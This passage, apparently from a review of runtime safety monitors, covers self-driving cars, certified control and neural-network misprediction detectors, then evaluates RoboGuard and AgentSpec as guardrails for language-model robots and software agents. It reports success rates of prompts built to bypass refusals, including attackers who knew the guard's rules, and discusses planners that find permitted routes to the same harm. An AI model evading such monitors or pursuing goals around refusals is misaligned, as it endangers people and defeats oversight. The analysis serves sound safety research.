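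*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) makes the opposite choice. It assigns responsibilities to road users so that no accident happens if everybody meets theirs. For instance, a car has to leave enough room to stop if the car in front brakes hard. Suppose both are travelling at 20 m/s, and the car in front can stop in 25 metres. The car behind travels 10 metres during its half-second reaction time and another 40 metres while braking at 5 m/s². It needs 50 metres to stop, so the gap must be at least 25 metres.

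This calculation is easy to verify, but the positions and speeds come from the car's full perception system. If the network misses a lorry, the rule can't account for it, and the car may continue. Jackson and colleagues conclude that RSS can be tolerant and sensitive but probably not verifiable. They judge both systems by their design, without testing either. They consider such monitors insufficient to ensure safety, but don't call them useless.

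### Making the controller supply the evidence

Their own solution, *certified control*, relies on the difference between finding an answer and checking it. The main controller must submit a *certificate* with each proposed action, containing sensor data that support the claim that the action is safe. The monitor checks this certificate instead of interpreting the surroundings itself. The sensors sign their data cryptographically, so the controller can select measurements but can't alter or invent them.

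For driving straight ahead, the certificate contains LiDAR points. Each point is evidence that nothing blocked the laser beam on its way there. The monitor makes three checks:

- **Distance:** no point is closer than the car's stopping distance.
- **Spread:** the points extend across the whole width and height of the lane.
- **Density:** the gaps between neighbouring points are small enough.

Suppose the stopping distance is 20 metres and a branch lies 12 metres ahead. The certificate fails the distance check if the controller includes the reflections from the branch, and fails the density check if the controller wrongly discards them as snow, because that leaves a gap. Snowflakes are small and scattered, so the controller can usually leave them out without making a large gap. The controller still has the difficult job of recognising snow, but a mistake there can't hide a large obstacle.

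The guarantee is that, within the stopping distance, the lane contains no obstacle both wider and taller than the permitted gaps. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code makes the specified checks. They also used Z3, an automatic theorem prover, to test the geometrical step for rows of up to 99 points.

They tried the method on a model car one-tenth of full size, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The monitor accepted certificates when confetti was falling but the road was clear. When the researchers made the controller discard the cables as well, the monitor rejected the certificate. (The paper calls the first result evidence of sensitivity and the second evidence of tolerance, but by its own definitions it is the other way round.)

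The monitor had 32 lines of code, while the controller had 2,162. All but 98 of the controller's lines came from two existing software libraries, which engineers would also have to verify if safety depended on them.

The guarantee also has gaps. The check can miss a tall, thin pole, and it can reject a paper bag as if it were a rock. Each certificate covers only one moment, so showing that a lane is empty doesn't show that a child won't run into it. If a bug stops the controller from producing a good certificate, the monitor intervenes even when the road is clear. Jackson and colleagues accept these unnecessary interventions but acknowledge that they are a problem where intervening is itself risky.

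Another weakness in the code as printed is that the monitor doesn't check the stopping distance, lane boundaries and permitted gaps supplied with the certificate. If a faulty controller supplied a stopping distance of 2 metres instead of 20, the monitor could approve a fatal action. Designers would have to set these values inside the monitor or get them from a source they trust. In the experiments, the stopping distance was always the one for top speed, because the model car couldn't measure its speed accurately enough.

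Lane markings are harder to certify than empty space because a painted line is a social convention rather than a physical barrier. A lane certificate contains the camera image and the proposed lane lines. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, then uses classical image processing to check that they match markings in the image.

On recordings from openpilot, a driving system that finds lanes with a neural network, the monitor caught several wrong lane lines. Openpilot corrected all of them itself within a few seconds. The monitor also rejected lanes when other cars hid the markings or the paint had faded. A check took 0.18 seconds on a laptop, and a car at 30 m/s travels more than 5 metres in that time.

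A bright reflection on a concrete barrier can look like a lane line in an image. The researchers imitated this by sticking one of two lines of tape to a raised platform. A version of the monitor that also required LiDAR points on the ground rejected the false lane. But this version relied on the controller's estimate of where the ground was, so the trusted base again included part of the complicated perception. The researchers had not formally verified either lane monitor.

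### Recognising a bad prediction

If the controller can't supply checkable evidence, designers can monitor the network itself for signs that its prediction is wrong. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish several causes of wrong predictions. A dog may run across the road although the training data had no category for dogs. Fog or a damaged sensor may change the image. An object may belong to a known category but look unusual, like an overturned lorry. Somebody may also have altered an object to deceive the network. Even the best networks make mistakes on ordinary images.

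The survey groups the methods of detection by what the monitor examines. These are typical examples:

| What the monitor examines | How it detects a problem | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The network's uncertainty | Runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and compares the answers | Accurate methods are too slow, and fast ones are unreliable |
| The image | A second network tries to reconstruct it, and a large error suggests an unfamiliar scene | The second network may find different scenes difficult |
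| Activity inside the network | Compares it with patterns recorded during training | Nobody has reliable guidance on which layer to monitor |
| A series of predictions | Looks for objects that appear and disappear between frames | Most such methods suit only object detection |
| Another sensor | Compares the predicted shapes with LiDAR measurements | Geometry can't confirm what an object is |

Much of this research is about detecting unfamiliar images, but a network may recognise a pedestrian in an unusual coat and miss one in an ordinary street scene. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by whether they detect wrong predictions. When the same group tested monitors this way in an earlier study, most of those based on unfamiliarity raised many false alarms and missed many errors.

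Percentages can make such a monitor look better than it is. Suppose a network misreads 1 image in 100, and its monitor catches 90% of the misread images but also rejects 5% of those read correctly. Out of 10,000 images, the monitor rejects 90 that were misread and 495 that were read correctly. At ten images per second, it raises a false alarm about every two seconds. Its accuracy is 95%, lower than the 99% of a monitor that never raised an alarm.

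After an alarm, the simplest reaction is to switch to a controller that doesn't need the neural network, but a car that needs the network to find pedestrians has no such controller. Many systems therefore brake hard, which is dangerous on a motorway, or hand control to a human driver, who may not react in time.

Some reactions are meant to improve the prediction instead. The system can use software to remove fog from the image, switch to a backup sensor or examine part of the scene at higher resolution. Ferreira and colleagues also suggest using a broader category, so that a network that can't distinguish a car from a truck would report "vehicle". This is useful if the system should react to both in the same way, but not if the choice is between a pedestrian and a shadow.

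Whether any of this makes the car safer depends on the whole system. Mistaking a tree for a street lamp may have no effect on how the car drives, whereas missing a pedestrian can be fatal. A better evaluation runs the same scenarios with and without the monitor. The survey cites three measures from Guérin and colleagues: *safety gain*, *residual hazard* and *availability loss*. In a simplified example, a simulated car has 20 collisions in 1,000 journeys without the monitor. With it, the car has 5 collisions but abandons 60 journeys needlessly. The safety gain is the 15 collisions prevented, the residual hazard is the 5 that remain, and the availability loss is the 60 abandoned journeys.

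Simulation makes this comparison possible because researchers can repeat a scene exactly, but the simulated world differs from the real one. On real roads, someone first has to establish what was in front of the car. The survey reports that a combination of monitors prevented every runway departure in a simulated aircraft-taxiing experiment, which is promising but covers only one task and one set of scenarios.

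### RoboGuard for robots that take instructions

A *language model*, a neural network trained to produce text, can turn an instruction such as "see whether anyone left a window open" into a plan for a robot. The robot can then do jobs nobody programmed it to do, but its designers can no longer list every dangerous request. A request to park in front of a door, for example, is usually harmless, but it is dangerous if the door is an emergency exit and the building is on fire.

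*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboGuard, which sits between the language model that plans and the robot that acts. The designers write general rules in plain English. The main tests used three: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas.

A second language model applies these rules to the robot's current map, which lists places and objects and how they connect. This model never receives the user's instructions, so they can't influence it directly. It writes its conclusions in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for conditions on sequences of events. If somebody is standing in region 3, for example, it could write

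G(!goto(region_3)),

which means that the robot must never go to region 3. A conventional program then tests the proposed plan against all the formulas, action by action. If the plan complies, the robot carries it out. If not, RoboGuard substitutes behaviour that does. The paper describes this as keeping to the user's wishes as far as safety allows, but the printed algorithm accepts or discards the plan as a whole.

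Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result always complies with RoboGuard's formulas, but they can't prove that the formulas are right, because a language model writes them. Engineers could examine Elektra's rules for months before a train depended on them, whereas a robot may rely on RoboGuard's formulas only seconds after the model writes them.

The researchers tested seven harmful tasks, such as blocking an exit or colliding with a person, each in ten wordings and three simulated settings, for a total of 210 trials per type of prompt. When they simply asked for the harmful task, the planner refused almost every time, even without RoboGuard. When they used prompts designed to bypass these refusals, the robot accepted harmful plans in up to 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard, compared with 2.3% for the same type of prompt with it.

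The paper's conclusion gives the rate as under 3%, but this leaves out the two hardest tests, in which the program that wrote the prompts had access to RoboGuard's formulas. In those tests the rate was 3.8%, or 5.2% when the program also had the map.

In trials with a real four-wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful prompts that had succeeded without it. Even if the trials were independent, 35 successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of about 8%. The robot also completed all ten harmless tasks with RoboGuard switched on, but these were tasks such as inspecting a plant or finding a place to sit. They are weak evidence of how RoboGuard handles borderline requests, such as fetching a hammer for a carpenter, and some of its failures came from not recognising that a hammer could be a weapon.

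The results also depended on how the second model was set up. In the simulated office building, harmful plans got through in 4.3% of trials. The rate rose to 12.8% when the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step before writing its formulas, and to 25.7% when they also made its answers more random. Replacing or reconfiguring the model could therefore change the protection even if the three rules stayed the same.

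Both the planner and the second model were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, so they could make the same mistake. Hiding the user's instructions from the second model protects it against manipulation, but if GPT-4o doesn't recognise an object as dangerous, both the planner and RoboGuard may miss the danger. The figures are for GPT-4o only and may not apply to newer models. The paper measures each check in model queries (one) and *tokens*, or pieces of text (about 4,300), but a moving robot needs a limit in seconds.

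### AgentSpec for software agents

A *software agent* is a program in which a language model chooses actions such as running code or transferring money. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language for writing rules about such actions. Unlike RoboGuard's formulas, these rules stay fixed while the agent works. One of their examples concerns bank transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
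trigger
    Transfer
check
    !is_to_family_member
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

Before the agent makes a transfer, AgentSpec checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user for permission. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a prescribed action or prompt the language model to reconsider. AgentSpec can apply rules before an action, after the agent receives the result, and when the agent declares the task finished.

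The researchers tested the language on three kinds of system. For an agent that writes and runs Python programs, they used 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The paper reports that AgentSpec intercepted over 90% of the unsafe programs. Summed across categories, its results show that the agent tried to run code in 422 cases and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. Most of the unflagged cases came from two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the requested fault. Without these categories, the rules flagged 91%. The researchers examined the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary.

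For household tasks, the rules stopped every hazardous instruction in the test. Without them, the agent carried out 79% of those in the worst category. The rules reduced the share of safe tasks it completed only slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. For a self-driving system, the rules prevented traffic violations in all eight scenarios.

These are good results for known hazards. But the researchers wrote the rules from the risk descriptions that came with the test data, so the tests don't show how well the rules would cover a danger nobody had described.

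They also had o1, an OpenAI model they considered the best available at the time, write rules automatically. Its rules stopped 87% of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For household tasks, the paper describes 95.56% both as the share of risky cases stopped and as *precision*, the share of alarms that were justified. It also gives a *recall* of 70.96%, which normally means the share of risky cases stopped. That share can't be both 95.56% and 70.96%, so it is unclear whether the rules missed about 4% of the dangers or 29%.

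Some of the generated rules had mistakes. One rule banned all pouring to prevent spills, so the robot couldn't water a plant. Another made the car stop abruptly for any obstacle within 5 metres. For sensitive files, the model sometimes just listed the examples it had received, so the rule missed similar files.

The researchers' own rule for pouring instead lists the objects that may get wet, such as houseplants, and stops the robot from pouring onto anything else. Forgetting to list an object then makes the robot less useful but causes no damage. This is close to the interlocking's principle that a missing approval counts as a refusal. Such a list suits pouring better than writing programs, because nobody can list all the harmless programs.

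AgentSpec checked the conditions in less than 3 milliseconds on average, while a typical run of the coding agent took 25 seconds. The checking time doesn't include the time a user needs to answer a question. AgentSpec works inside the software that runs the agent, so it is less separate from the agent than a safety bag on its own computer. Some of its rules examine the text of a program instead of its effects. If the text doesn't show which file the program will delete, a restriction in the operating system would be more dependable.

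### The assumptions behind the rules

The dosing pump had three tests, and even the Elektra prototype needed only 100 to 200 safety assertions. But a household robot can combine hundreds of objects in ways its designers never considered. General rules such as "do not harm others" cover more of these combinations only because something interprets them, and this interpreter is much harder to verify than a comparison of two numbers.

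The supervisor must also be able to observe the facts its rules depend on. In one of RoboGuard's trials, a user told the robot to collide with a person when its map showed nobody. RoboGuard had no one to protect yet, so it let the robot explore and wrote the necessary formula after the robot had found a person. This worked because the robot detected the person in time, but Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly wrong map would make RoboGuard fail. For a software agent, the missing fact may be somebody's intention. If a user asks the agent to send Bob $100, it may not know whether Bob is the user's son or a new colleague with the same name.

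Stopping is not always safe for a software agent either. Suppose an agent switches off a web server to install an update, and the supervisor then vetoes the installation. Even if the veto is justified, the server is left off. As with the robot in the forklift lane, the supervisor would have to approve the whole sequence in advance or have a safe way to undo the steps already taken, and some steps, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

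Most safety arguments assume that the main controller may be faulty, but not that it may find ways around the rules. A planner that keeps pursuing its goal after a refusal may find a permitted way to cause the same harm. Graceful degradation carries this risk because it depends on a planner that looks for alternatives.

A low failure rate per attempt offers limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each harmful request had an independent 2.3% chance of getting past RoboGuard, someone who tried 30 times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.

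A stopping-distance check doesn't have this weakness, because it applies whatever the reason for the request. A robot can therefore use RoboGuard to judge its destination and a conventional safety bag near the motors to limit its speed. If RoboGuard missed a plan to hit somebody, the safety bag could still stop the robot if its scanner detected the person. The safety bag would not stop a robot from secretly filming someone, because the robot's movements could be safe.
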